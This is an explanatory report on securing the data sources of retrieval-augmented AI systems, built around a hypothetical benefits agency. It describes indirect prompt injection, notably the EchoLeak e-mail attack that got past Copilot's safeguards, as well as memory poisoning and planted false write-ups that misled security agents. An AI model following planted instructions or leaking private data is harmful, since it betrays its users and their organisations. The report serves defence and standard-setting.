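# Security standards for data sources used by retrieval-augmented AI systems

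## How a retrieval-augmented system uses its data sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. A data source is any store or feed the system can fetch content from when it answers, such as a document library, a mailbox, a licensed database or the open web. The documents the system can retrieve are its corpus. Anyone who can change the corpus can change the answers, so the system's security depends on its data sources as well as its model. There appears to be no binding standard specifically for these sources yet, though several official documents address parts of the subject.

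Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and trained part of the search component together with the model. Most operators now use a supplier's finished model without changing it. In *Securing RAG*, Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025) called the design the "de facto industry standard" for user-facing language applications.

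A hypothetical benefits agency runs such an assistant for its caseworkers and, in a more limited form, for the public. The assistant answers from official rules, which the agency's policy department publishes; staff notes, in which managers record how to handle awkward cases; and a legal database of tribunal decisions, which the agency licenses from a commercial publisher. The agency is the system operator, meaning that it runs the system and chooses the sources. Each source has a source owner, the person or body responsible for its content. The publisher is the source owner of the legal database, and the agency can control what it does only through their contract.

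Real systems come close to this. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, has built a public assistant that answers from official guidance. GDS's October 2025 record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes the design in some detail. HM Treasury's *HERMeS* is a chatbot for the ministry's staff that answers from internal documents, much as the agency's assistant answers from its staff notes.

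### One question, from source to answer

A caseworker types, "A claimant on the housing supplement has started a job of twelve hours a week. Does the supplement stop?" Much of what determines the answer happened before she typed the question.

The agency first had to collect its documents and turn web pages, PDFs and tables into plain text. At this point an operator can apply an admission check, a test that a document must pass before it enters the corpus. GDS, for example, filters more than 700,000 pages down to about 100,000. Its filter uses metadata (data about a page, such as its document type) to drop whole documents that are likely to contain personal data, and some that do not suit a chatbot.

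Software then splits each document into passages short enough to search. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words. The standard system used as a baseline in *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) had passages of 300 tokens (words or parts of words), with a 20% overlap between neighbours. GDS splits along headings and gets roughly 700,000 passages from its 100,000 pages. Splitting at fixed lengths is quick and predictable, but it cuts text in mid-thought (Tang, Li and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, 2026). Suppose one sentence in the agency's rules continues the supplement for anyone who works fewer than sixteen hours a week, and the next excludes claimants under 25. If the cut falls between them, the system may retrieve the rule without its exception, and the caseworker gets a wrong answer even though nobody has tampered with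 anything.

Splitting can also strip a passage of its context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata. If the agency skips this, the model receives both a manager's note from 2019 and last week's regulation as text with no date or author.

An embedding model next converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embeddings and the passages together form the index, the searchable copy of the corpus. When the caseworker's question arrives, the system converts it into an embedding too and looks for passages with similar embeddings. In the design of Lewis and colleagues, the system scores each passage with an inner product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With lists of two numbers, a question at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.75 against a passage at (0.8, 0.3)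 and 0.18 against one at (0.1, 0.9). The baseline in *Keyword search is all you need* used 1,024 numbers for each passage.

This score measures only similarity of meaning, not whether a passage is true, current or official, so a forged staff note about part-time work scores the same as a genuine one with the same wording. Operators can partly correct for this. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that GDS reviewed every type of document on the site and gave each a weight, so that more current and relevant material ranks higher. Many systems also run a keyword search alongside the embedding search, and Tang and colleagues consider keyword search safer for identifiers and proper names. A question that cites "regulation 14", for example, needs that regulation rather than a similar one.

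The system keeps only the best few passages, at most five in the baseline just mentioned. For the caseworker, these might be the rule on working hours, a staff note on irregular shifts and a tribunal decision on unpaid training. Software then assembles the prompt, which is the text the model receives. It usually contains the operator's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages, one after another. Because instructions and evidence arrive in the same text, the model may follow a sentence in a staff note that is worded as a command. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the model will read, so that it follows them as if they came from the user.

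Finally, the model writes that the supplement continues because twelve hours is below the limit. A well-built system adds links to the passages it used. GDS lists the source pages under each answer and runs a second automatic check on the text before the user sees it.

How far do the passages determine the answer? Lewis and colleagues wrote the dependence down as a sum:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

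Here *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *z* a passage. The first factor is the passage's share of the retrieval score, and the second is the probability that the model gives answer *y* given that passage. Passages outside the best *k* contribute nothing, so an attacker has to get a planted document retrieved before it can do any harm. Most present systems drop the weighting and put all the chosen passages into one prompt, but the probability of an answer still depends on the model as well as on the documents. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the right answer, using what the model had absorbed in training. GDS instructs its model to ignore its training data. That is sensible, but the model may not follow the instruction, and even perfect control of the corpus would leave some of the answer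 outside the operator's control.

### Retrieved data and training data

Training stores what a model learns in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Changing what it has learned afterwards is laborious. Further training needs access to the parameters, which suppliers of closed models do not give, and Tang and colleagues add that it can degrade what the model could already do. Researchers have tried storing a corpus in separate trained modules that plug into the model, but *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) notes that adding or revising a fact then requires retraining or rebuilding the module.

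A corpus can be updated without retraining the model. If the agency raises the limit from sixteen hours to eighteen, an editor changes the page, software indexes the new passages, and the next caseworker who asks gets the new figure. In GOV.UK Chat, indexing is automatic because the publishing software sends a message to the index whenever someone publishes or updates a page. GDS does not train the model, which comes from Anthropic.

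An error or a forgery takes effect just as fast. It is also easier to undo, because the system can no longer retrieve a passage once the operator deletes it from the index. But if the policy department withdraws a page and the index keeps its copy, the assistant will keep answering from the withdrawn page.

The two kinds of data also differ in who can change them. Only the supplier can alter the parameters of a closed model, but policy editors, every manager who writes staff notes, and the publisher's employees can change the agency's corpus. None of them needs any knowledge of AI to change what the assistant tells people. An attacker can therefore steer the output without touching the model or the user's prompt, which *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats as the central problem of the field.

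### Retrieval without an index

So far the agency has prepared an index in advance, usually in a vector database, which is software that stores and compares embeddings. Many current systems use no prepared index for some or all of their sources. Ammann and colleagues already treated the vector database as optional in 2025, and more than the kind of storage has changed since then.

In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides when and where the system searches. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides as it works whether to search, how to word the query, which source to use and when to stop. The agency's assistant might open the rule on working hours, search the legal database for decisions on what counts as "work", and then search the open web for a judgment too recent to be in the database. GDS has said it will experiment with agents for its own assistant.

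Such an agent may not need embeddings either. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent ordinary command-line tools, chiefly grep, a program that finds exact strings of text in files, and let it search the raw documents. On a benchmark of questions that take many steps of searching, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 69% for an agent that used the same model and an embedding-based retriever. The whole run cost $1,016 with the command-line tools and $1,440 with the retriever. The gain in accuracy came more from working closely within the right documents than from finding more of them.

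In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) ran a similar comparison on 116 questions about stored conversations. Text search was again generally more accurate, but the scores depended heavily on which agent software ran the search, so the software may explain the result as much as the search method does. Li and colleagues still regard the index as effective for large collections that seldom change, and a database of old tribunal decisions is such a collection.

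A standard that covered only vector databases would therefore miss much of what it was meant to cover. It would also miss a difference that matters for security. When operators build an index, they can run an admission check on each document before anyone can retrieve it. An agent that opens a shared folder or web page directly gets whatever is there at that moment. In the agency's case, a manager could alter a staff note at ten o'clock and a caseworker could receive the altered advice a minute later, with no check in between.

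### What security means for a corpus

Security specialists usually divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Xu and colleagues sort attacks on retrieved knowledge this way, as does the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI in its guide of 17 November 2026, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*. The guide also covers how systems access, select and use external sources. ANSSI warns that attackers already use some of the published attacks.

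Integrity means that nobody has changed, added or removed a document without authority. If an outsider adds a forged staff note with a limit of ten hours to the agency's library, the assistant may tell the caseworker to stop the supplement, with a link to the forged note as evidence. This is an example of poisoning, which means placing or altering documents so that the system gives the answers an attacker wants. A document can have integrity and still be wrong, as when the right person publishes an official rule in the right way but with a typing error in it.

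Availability means that the system can answer legitimate questions when people ask them. An agency might lose access to its legal database because a server fails or a licence lapses. Xu and colleagues describe a more unusual threat to availability, in which text planted in the corpus causes the model to refuse questions it should answer.

For confidentiality, Xu and colleagues use the idea of protected knowledge, which is content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits. For example, the agency's staff notes might list the discrepancies that trigger a fraud check. A caseworker needs that list, but a claimant must not be able to extract it through a series of innocent-looking questions. Ammann and colleagues report that attackers can reconstruct the original text from the embeddings in an index with high accuracy, and conclude that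 embeddings need the same protection as the text.

### Guideline, standard, legal duty and audit

A guideline is advice. For example, ANSSI offers the recommendations in its 2024 *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* as they stand and leaves each organisation's IT managers to validate them first. A guideline might recommend that the benefits agency track where its documents come from.

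A technical standard turns such advice into requirements that someone can check, for example that every passage in the index must carry the name of its source owner and the date of its last change. Following a standard is normally voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it. A legal duty, such as the duty to protect claimants' personal data, binds the agency whether or not it agrees, and breaking it has legal consequences. Legal duties tend to specify the result but give little detail about the method, which a standard can supply.

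An official document can contain both binding rules and advice. *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), from the French state's digital directorate (DINUM), regulates the use of AI in government software development. It makes rules 1 to 17 mandatory and presents rules 18 to 20 as guidance. Readers need to check the status of each provision to know what an official text requires, because the title seldom makes this clear.

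An audit checks evidence against requirements set in advance. An auditor at the agency would sample passages from the index, check each for an owner and a date, and trace some back to the original document. A published description of a system, however frank, is not an audit. For example, GDS states that its filter removes documents likely to contain personal data, but an auditor would look for personal data in the pages the filter kept.

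## Which data sources a standard would cover

A standard has to define what counts as a data source before it can set requirements for one. If an auditor asked the benefits agency for a list of its data sources, the agency would probably name the official rules, the staff notes and the legal database. But if the assistant can also open caseworkers' mailboxes, search the web and keep notes on earlier conversations, that list would leave out half the sources, including the ones that strangers can write to.

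### A definition for a rule

This report has so far defined a data source as any store or feed the system can fetch content from when it answers. The definition includes sources the system rarely uses, because an attacker needs only one retrieval. If a rule covered only regularly used sources, the agency could omit the mailboxes on the ground that caseworkers rarely ask about e-mail. The definition also covers sources without an index, such as a folder that an agent searches with grep.

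The words "when it answers" exclude training data, which leaves a gap. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that found articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. A chatbot could therefore repeat the network's claims without fetching anything. Only the model's developer can do much about that, so training data belongs in rules for developers.

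The definition also misses the common case of a user pasting someone else's text into the chat window. When a caseworker pastes in a claimant's letter, the system has fetched nothing, but the model receives the same outside text as if the system had fetched the letter. A rule could cover this by counting a pasted or uploaded document as a source if somebody other than the user wrote it.

Stored memory, meaning the notes a system keeps for later use, falls within the definition because it is a store the system reads from. Operators may overlook it because it looks like part of the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats retrieved and remembered information as separate states, each with its own questions about provenance, accuracy, legal basis and retention. This distinction is presented as the paper's own working vocabulary,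 but it is useful for a standard.

### Who can write to a source, and who answers for it

A source's risk depends more on who can write to it and who is responsible for its contents than on where it is stored. A mailbox sits on the agency's own password-protected servers, but anyone who knows the address can put text in it.

| Class of source | Example at the agency | Who can write to it | Who answers for the content |
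|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled internal records | Official rules | A few named editors | The policy department |
| Staff-editable libraries | Staff notes | Any manager | The agency, often without a named person |
| Content sent by outsiders | E-mails, letters, uploaded forms | Anyone who can contact the agency | The sender, who may be unknown or hostile |
| Licensed feeds | Tribunal decisions | The publisher's employees | The publisher, under its contract |
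| Open web | Recent judgments found by searching | Anyone | Each site's publisher, who owes the agency nothing |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier conversations | The assistant, drawing on whatever it has read | The agency |

Documents move between these classes. If a caseworker saves a claimant's attachment in the folder of staff notes, the claimant's words now sit among documents that managers wrote. A standard that assigned a class to each store would let the attachment gain trust simply by being moved. It would be safer to class each document by who wrote it, and to change that class only after someone with the authority to do so has reviewed the text. The operator then needs a reliable record of each document's provenance.

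The class indicates only how many people could have planted something in a source without breaking in. A source in a high class may still be unsafe, since an attacker may break into a closed corpus.

### E-mail and the EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read the e-mails and files its user has access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending a single e-mail. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

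*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The outsider's e-mail looked like ordinary business text but contained instructions meant for the assistant, which makes this a case of indirect prompt injection. The outsider needed no account, inside help or malicious attachment. When the employee later asked Copilot about work, Copilot retrieved the e-mail together with internal documents and followed the instructions. It put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions and two further safeguards against data leaving through an answer, but the researchers got past all three.

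Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no attack on any of them. EchoLeak shows what an attacker could have done, but nobody has shown that it caused harm. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

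The same work describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. Researchers again planted instructions in an e-mail and reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests. The data left from the service's servers, so a victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft in its own monitoring. Because two products from different companies had the same weakness, the standard needs to cover e-mail as a source that outsiders can write to, however well the mail server is protected.

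### The open web and the Pravda audits

A single web page can reach every assistant that searches the web, whereas an e-mail reaches one organisation at a time. The best-known attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argues that it targets AI systems more than human readers. An audit by NewsGuard, the news-rating company where Sadeghi and Blachez work, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

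NewsGuard tested 15 false claims on each of ten chatbots, phrasing each claim as an innocent question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 48.2% of the 450 answers debunked the claim and 18.2% were inconclusive. Daly reports in *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots* that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles.

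A peer-reviewed reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reports a far lower rate. In April 2025 the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions each, four times from each of two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, but only four of these used the links to support the claim. The links appeared when a question concerned a narrow detail that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such a gap a data void and think it explains the results better than successful manipulation of the models does. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for counting some claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the loaded questions by saying that people with an agenda do use chatbots this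 way.

The largest of the 2026 tests produced results closer to the critics' view. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, automatically generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the propaganda, and the share was lower for the news-based questions. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable news far more often.

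Another fairly reassuring test covered false claims from China and Iran as well as Russia. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The automatic summaries above the search results did worse than both.

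Yet tests that ask about data voids can easily produce alarming figures. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test built entirely from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that named the source and cast doubt on it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, but Mistral did so in only 20%.

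Rates of 5% and 70% can both be right, because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things as repetition. For an operator, the important figure is how many of its users' questions fall into data voids. A national newspaper will have covered a war in detail, but perhaps nobody outside the agency has written about a housing supplement in one district. If someone published a false page about the supplement, a search would find few other pages on the subject.

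Web search also changes how chatbots respond when they lack a good source. In NewsGuard's wider audits of false claims in the news, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024. A year later, after gaining live web search, they never declined. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, The Decoder reports. It was just over 28% by January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The questions changed between audits, so the trend is only a rough guide.

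### When an agent acts on what it reads

An agent may act on a false document before any person has seen it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody believes it. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studies this risk in agents that analyse software vulnerabilities. These agents consult write-ups, which are security researchers' published accounts of how a flaw works.

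Park and colleagues built a corpus of 8,651 write-ups and planted one false write-up for each task. Each false write-up took them 30 to 60 minutes to write. A typical one might acknowledge a real flaw but claim that some built-in protection made it harmless. It gave the agent no instructions, so a filter that looks for planted commands would find nothing.

The researchers used 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. In one comparison, where the agents had no competing account of the problem, those running on Claude adopted the false claim in all five challenges tested, and those running on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in nine out of nine. Adopting a false claim led agents, for example, to give up on a real flaw or pursue an attack that could not work.

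Agents rejected a false claim when the source code they could see contradicted it. When they had to rely on their training alone, the result depended on the model, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted. Both accepted claims about how an outside component behaves when it runs, which they could not see from the code. None of the agents tried to check the component's version or test its behaviour. With the real vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous flaws but accepted seven of eight false claims about flaws that became public after its training data ended.

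These numbers warrant caution. In some tests the researchers gave the false write-up directly to the agent, and in others they removed competing correct documents. For the real vulnerabilities, they also classified each claim partly by whether the agent had accepted it, which makes the close match between class and outcome less informative. Newer models may reject more false claims. But no model can refute a claim using evidence it does not have, and the experiment and the audits of data voids both support this.

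An operator may copy thousands of public write-ups into its own index, as Park and colleagues did for their experiment. A standard should class such a collection with the open web, even though it looks like an internal library, because members of the public wrote it.

### The system's own memory

*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes memory poisoning as planting misleading or malicious items in an assistant's persistent memory. The effect of an ordinary prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, but a false item in memory may come back weeks later in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker.

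Suppose a claimant writes in a letter that the working limit is now ten hours. The assistant summarises the letter and saves "limit is ten hours" as a note. The agency later deletes the letter, but the note remains, with nothing to show that it came from a claimant. The next caseworker who asks about the limit could get the wrong figure from what looks like the assistant's own knowledge.

There is experimental evidence that such attacks can work. Park and colleagues cite earlier research, AgentPoison, in which poisoning an agent's memory or knowledge base redirected its behaviour. Evidence from systems in everyday use seems scarce, so the argument for covering memory rests mainly on how the attacks work. That is enough to justify a modest requirement that each note in memory should keep the class of the least trusted document it draws on. The operator has to be responsible for the memory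 as a whole, because it has no other owner.

### Duties of the source owner and the system operator

There is a good case for putting duties on the source owner. A policy department, for example, knows whether a rule is right, and when it corrects a page, the correction reaches every system that reads it. An operator with 100,000 pages cannot check that each one is accurate. But the owner of a public page seldom knows which systems read it or what they do with it. The operator chose the source, decides what the assistant may do with its content, and is the party an auditor can find.

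The classes help assign duties. The agency owns its official rules and staff notes and runs the assistant, so a standard can require its editors to keep documents correct and dated, and its technical staff to check what enters the corpus. The agency can place duties on the publisher of the legal database through their contract. For e-mail and the open web, the agency, as operator, has to take on nearly all the duties.

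An operator has no control over a web publisher. The two have no contract, they may be in different countries, and the publisher may be the attacker. Even government restrictions on a publisher do not automatically extend to chatbots. The European Union blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but in 2026 Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian state media, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

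An operator can, however, control what its own system fetches. A block list, which names sites to avoid, is the weaker way to do this. In GDI's test on Claude, a list of 191 sites cut the number of answers that drew on those sites from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13), though the sample was too small to be conclusive. The claims had presumably also spread to other sites. The Decoder reports a similar problem with Microsoft's Copilot, which in 2025 stopped quoting Pravda sites and began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK.

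An approved list lets the system fetch only from named sites, so a new propaganda site is excluded from the start. The list still needs care, because outsiders can write on many respectable sites. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that marketing firms already edit content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia to influence what chatbots retrieve. Restricting an agent to established sources also makes it least useful where events move fast and outside knowledge matters most, as Park and colleagues point out. The agency might reasonably give its public assistant a short list and its caseworkers a longer one.

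If outside content does come in, the operator can handle it separately. Reddy and Gujral recommend that a system never mix text from external senders with internal documents in the prompt, and that it mark the outside text and tell the model to treat it as having no authority. They add that Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to exclude external messages in certain contexts, though the system then misses some relevant information.

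A model may still ignore a marker, and markers do little against a document that is false but contains no instructions. To handle such documents, Park and colleagues told their agents to separate claims they could verify from those they could not. On five challenges, this reduced acceptance of the false claim from 100% to roughly zero. It worked because the agents could check claims against source code. An agent without such evidence could only classify the claim as unverified.

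The most dependable measure is to limit what outside content can trigger, because software can enforce the limit whatever the model outputs. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that data theft becomes a danger when one system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops this kind of attack. The agency could, for example, let its assistant summarise a claimant's e-mail but prevent it from opening other files or contacting any outside address while it does so.

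Actions need a similar limit. Park and colleagues recommend that an agent look for more evidence or defer to a person when its plan depends mainly on a claim it cannot verify. At the agency, a draft answer could draw on a web page, but a caseworker would have to confirm the rule before the supplement stopped.

These duties assume a single operator, but two organisations often share the role. With Copilot, Microsoft ran the software and its customers decided to use it on their mail. No customer could have repaired EchoLeak. When an organisation builds its own assistant on a supplier's model, the supplier may be the one unable to fix a problem. Nilsson-Julien describes a July 2026 study in which the think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers. OpenAI replied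 that the model tested was retired and available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished its raw models, which leave prompts and settings to the user, from its finished product.

Both replies may be fair, but they mean that an agency building on a raw model cannot count on the safeguards in the supplier's consumer product. A standard should therefore assign each duty to whoever controls what it covers. The agency would be responsible for connecting a mailbox to its assistant, and whoever runs the software would be responsible for what an e-mail in that mailbox can make the assistant do.

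## How provenance is recorded and what it proves

A document's provenance is the record of who made it, when, and what people or software have done to it since. The benefits agency needs this record if it wants to classify documents by author rather than by folder.

Provenance is easily confused with integrity, accuracy and authority. Integrity means that a document has not been changed without authorisation, accuracy means that its contents are true, and authority means that its author had the power to decide the matter. A document can have some of these properties and lack others. An official rule with a typing error lacks only accuracy. A caseworker's e-mail that gives the correct limit has a known author and is accurate, but it lacks authority because the caseworker cannot set the limit. If a standard required only "trustworthy sources", operators would have to guess which of these properties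 a source needed.

### One rule, from the editor to the passage

Suppose the policy department raises the working limit for the housing supplement from sixteen hours to eighteen. A full record for the new rule might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Document | HS-14, "Housing supplement: hours of work" | Publishing software |
| Source owner | Policy department | Publishing software |
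| Author | R. Hale, policy editor | The account that made the edit |
| Approver | D. Pryce, head of policy | The account that approved it |
| Version | 8, replacing 7 | Publishing software |
| Published | 2 March 2026, 09:30 | An outside time-stamping service |
| Applies from | 6 April 2026 | Typed in by Hale |
| Signature | Made with the policy department's key | Signing software |
| First transformation | Web page to plain text, 2 March, 09:31 | Indexing software |
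| Second transformation | Plain text split into nine passages at headings | Indexing software |
| Passage | 4 of 9, characters 2,310 to 2,905 | Indexing software |

The record begins when Hale logs in and edits the page. The publishing software copies her name from her account, so the author field identifies an account rather than a person. Pryce then approves the change from a separate account, and the software numbers the new version. The record needs both a publication date and an effective date because the rule takes effect five weeks after publication. With only the publication date, the assistant might apply the new limit too early.

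Next, the software adds a digital signature. It computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text, and combines it with a private key that only the department holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result:

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},H(d)),\qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},H(d),\sigma)\in\{\text{valid},\text{invalid}\}$$

Here *d* is the document, *H(d)* its hash and *σ* the signature. If anyone changes a character of the document, the hash changes and the check fails. A certificate, issued by an organisation that the checker already trusts, ties the public key to the policy department. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with access to the department's private key signed exactly this text. Its reliability as proof of origin depends on how well the department protects the key. The time-stamping service adds its own signed statement,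 which proves that the signature existed by 09:30 on 2 March but not when Hale wrote the rule.

The assistant's software then converts the page to plain text and splits it into passages. The department signed the whole page, but passage 4 is a fragment of a converted copy with a different hash, so nobody can check the signature using the passage alone. To keep the passage traceable to the signed page, the indexing software has to store the signed original and record the input and output of each step. A checker can then verify the signature on the page, repeat the conversion, extract characters 2,310 to 2,905 and compare them with the passage in the index. The indexing software can also sign its own part of the record, but that signature is evidence only about the conversion, not about the rule.

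Some entries in the table rest on better evidence than others. The indexing software carried out the conversion it recorded, whereas Hale only typed the date from which the rule applies. *Beyond the Document* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes a format that packages a finished document with its evidence and with signature files from its producer and approver, and it warns that an author's declaration of sources is not a verified account of how the work was done. A standard could require the record to mark each entry as declared by a person or observed by software.

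### Existing ways to write the record

No single format in wide use seems to cover the whole path from Hale's account to passage 4, but an agency could combine several that cover parts of it.

PROV, a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), supplies a vocabulary for describing provenance. In *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), an entity is a thing with a history, an activity is something that uses or produces entities, and an agent bears some responsibility for what happened. In these terms, passage 4 derives from the plain text, which derives from version 8 of the page. Version 8 is a revision of version 7 and is attributed to Hale, who acted on behalf of the policy department. *PROV-DM* illustrates why it is useful to record on whose behalf someone acted with the example of a student who publishes a web page for a university department. It may not matter which student published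 the page, but it may matter a great deal that the department asked for it.

PROV-DM is the most settled of the formats discussed here, having been a W3C Recommendation (the consortium's term for a finished standard) since April 2013. Related work continues. In *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization*, Moreau and Huynh (2024) submitted a way to write PROV records in a common web data format. But a PROV record only describes a source's history and doesn't prove it. The model deliberately doesn't specify how to establish that one thing derives from another, and a forger can fill in a record as easily as the agency can.

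The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, wrote its data provenance standards to describe datasets. In the talk *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Lisa Bobbitt of Cisco lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. The standards would suit the agency's licensed database of tribunal decisions, because the publisher could state in machine-readable form that caseworkers may see the full decisions but the public may not. They suit HS-14 less well, because a label for a whole dataset does not identify one version of one rule, let alone a passage.

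The standards organisation OASIS (2025) announced a committee to turn the Alliance's work into a formal standard, with Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat among its supporters. The latest text appears to be a committee draft of 7 May 2026, which OASIS opened for comment until 12 June in its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). The group behind the draft is still small. *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (Bobbitt, 2026) records six votes in favour, all from employees of Cisco, IBM and Blue Street Data. A regulator could use the draft's field names now, but requiring conformity would be premature because the text may change.

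Content Credentials put signed provenance into the file itself. Their specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A credential consists of assertions (such as "created" or "edited"), a claim that connects them to the signer, and a signature (C2PA, 2025). One compulsory assertion ties the credential to the file's content, so that later changes should make the check fail. Other assertions can name "ingredients", the earlier files used to make the current one, which could link the agency's plain text to the original page. Credentials rely on the same kind of certificate that PDF signatures have used since 2000, so an agency that only wants to sign PDFs need not wait for C2PA.

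C2PA's specification is changing quickly. In February, C2PA (2026) announced that version 2.3 had extended it to plain text documents, and version 2.4 followed in April. Also in April, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the system. They found that versions 2.2 to 2.4 fail to achieve even the two security goals C2PA claims: detecting tampering with the credential and detecting changes to the protected parts of a file.

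The C2PA specification lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the location stored in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. If the date on which HS-14 takes effect were in an unprotected part, anyone could change it without breaking the signature. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their advice arguably also applies to a rule that determines whether someone keeps a housing benefit. Version 2.3 includes some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns.

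Software development has the closest match for the agency's conversion and splitting steps, since code also passes through many automated steps before anyone uses it. With in-toto, a framework from New York University (NYU), a project's owner signs a list of the permitted steps and who may carry out each one. Each step then produces an attestation, a signed statement containing the hashes of its input and output files. A checker confirms that the right party performed each step and that the output of one step matches the input of the next. NYU's *Software Supply Chain Framework in-toto Graduates from CNCF* describes the result as a verifiable record from first coding to installation. In April 2025 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project, gave in-toto its highest maturity rating (CNCF (2025)).

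SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for such records. It used to cover only how software is built, but version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released for review in November 2025, added a track for how people change the source code. The final version is the same as that last draft. In the new track, Level 2 covers history and provenance, and Level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls. The agency could follow the same two steps, first keeping a reliable history of each page and then having the software refuse any unapproved edit. SLSA recommends a format for attestations but doesn't require it, and the same approach would be sensible in a standard for data sources. Both in-toto and SLSA are about software, however, so someone would still have to define the permitted steps for a collection of documents.

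### ContextNest and what an ordinary index lacks

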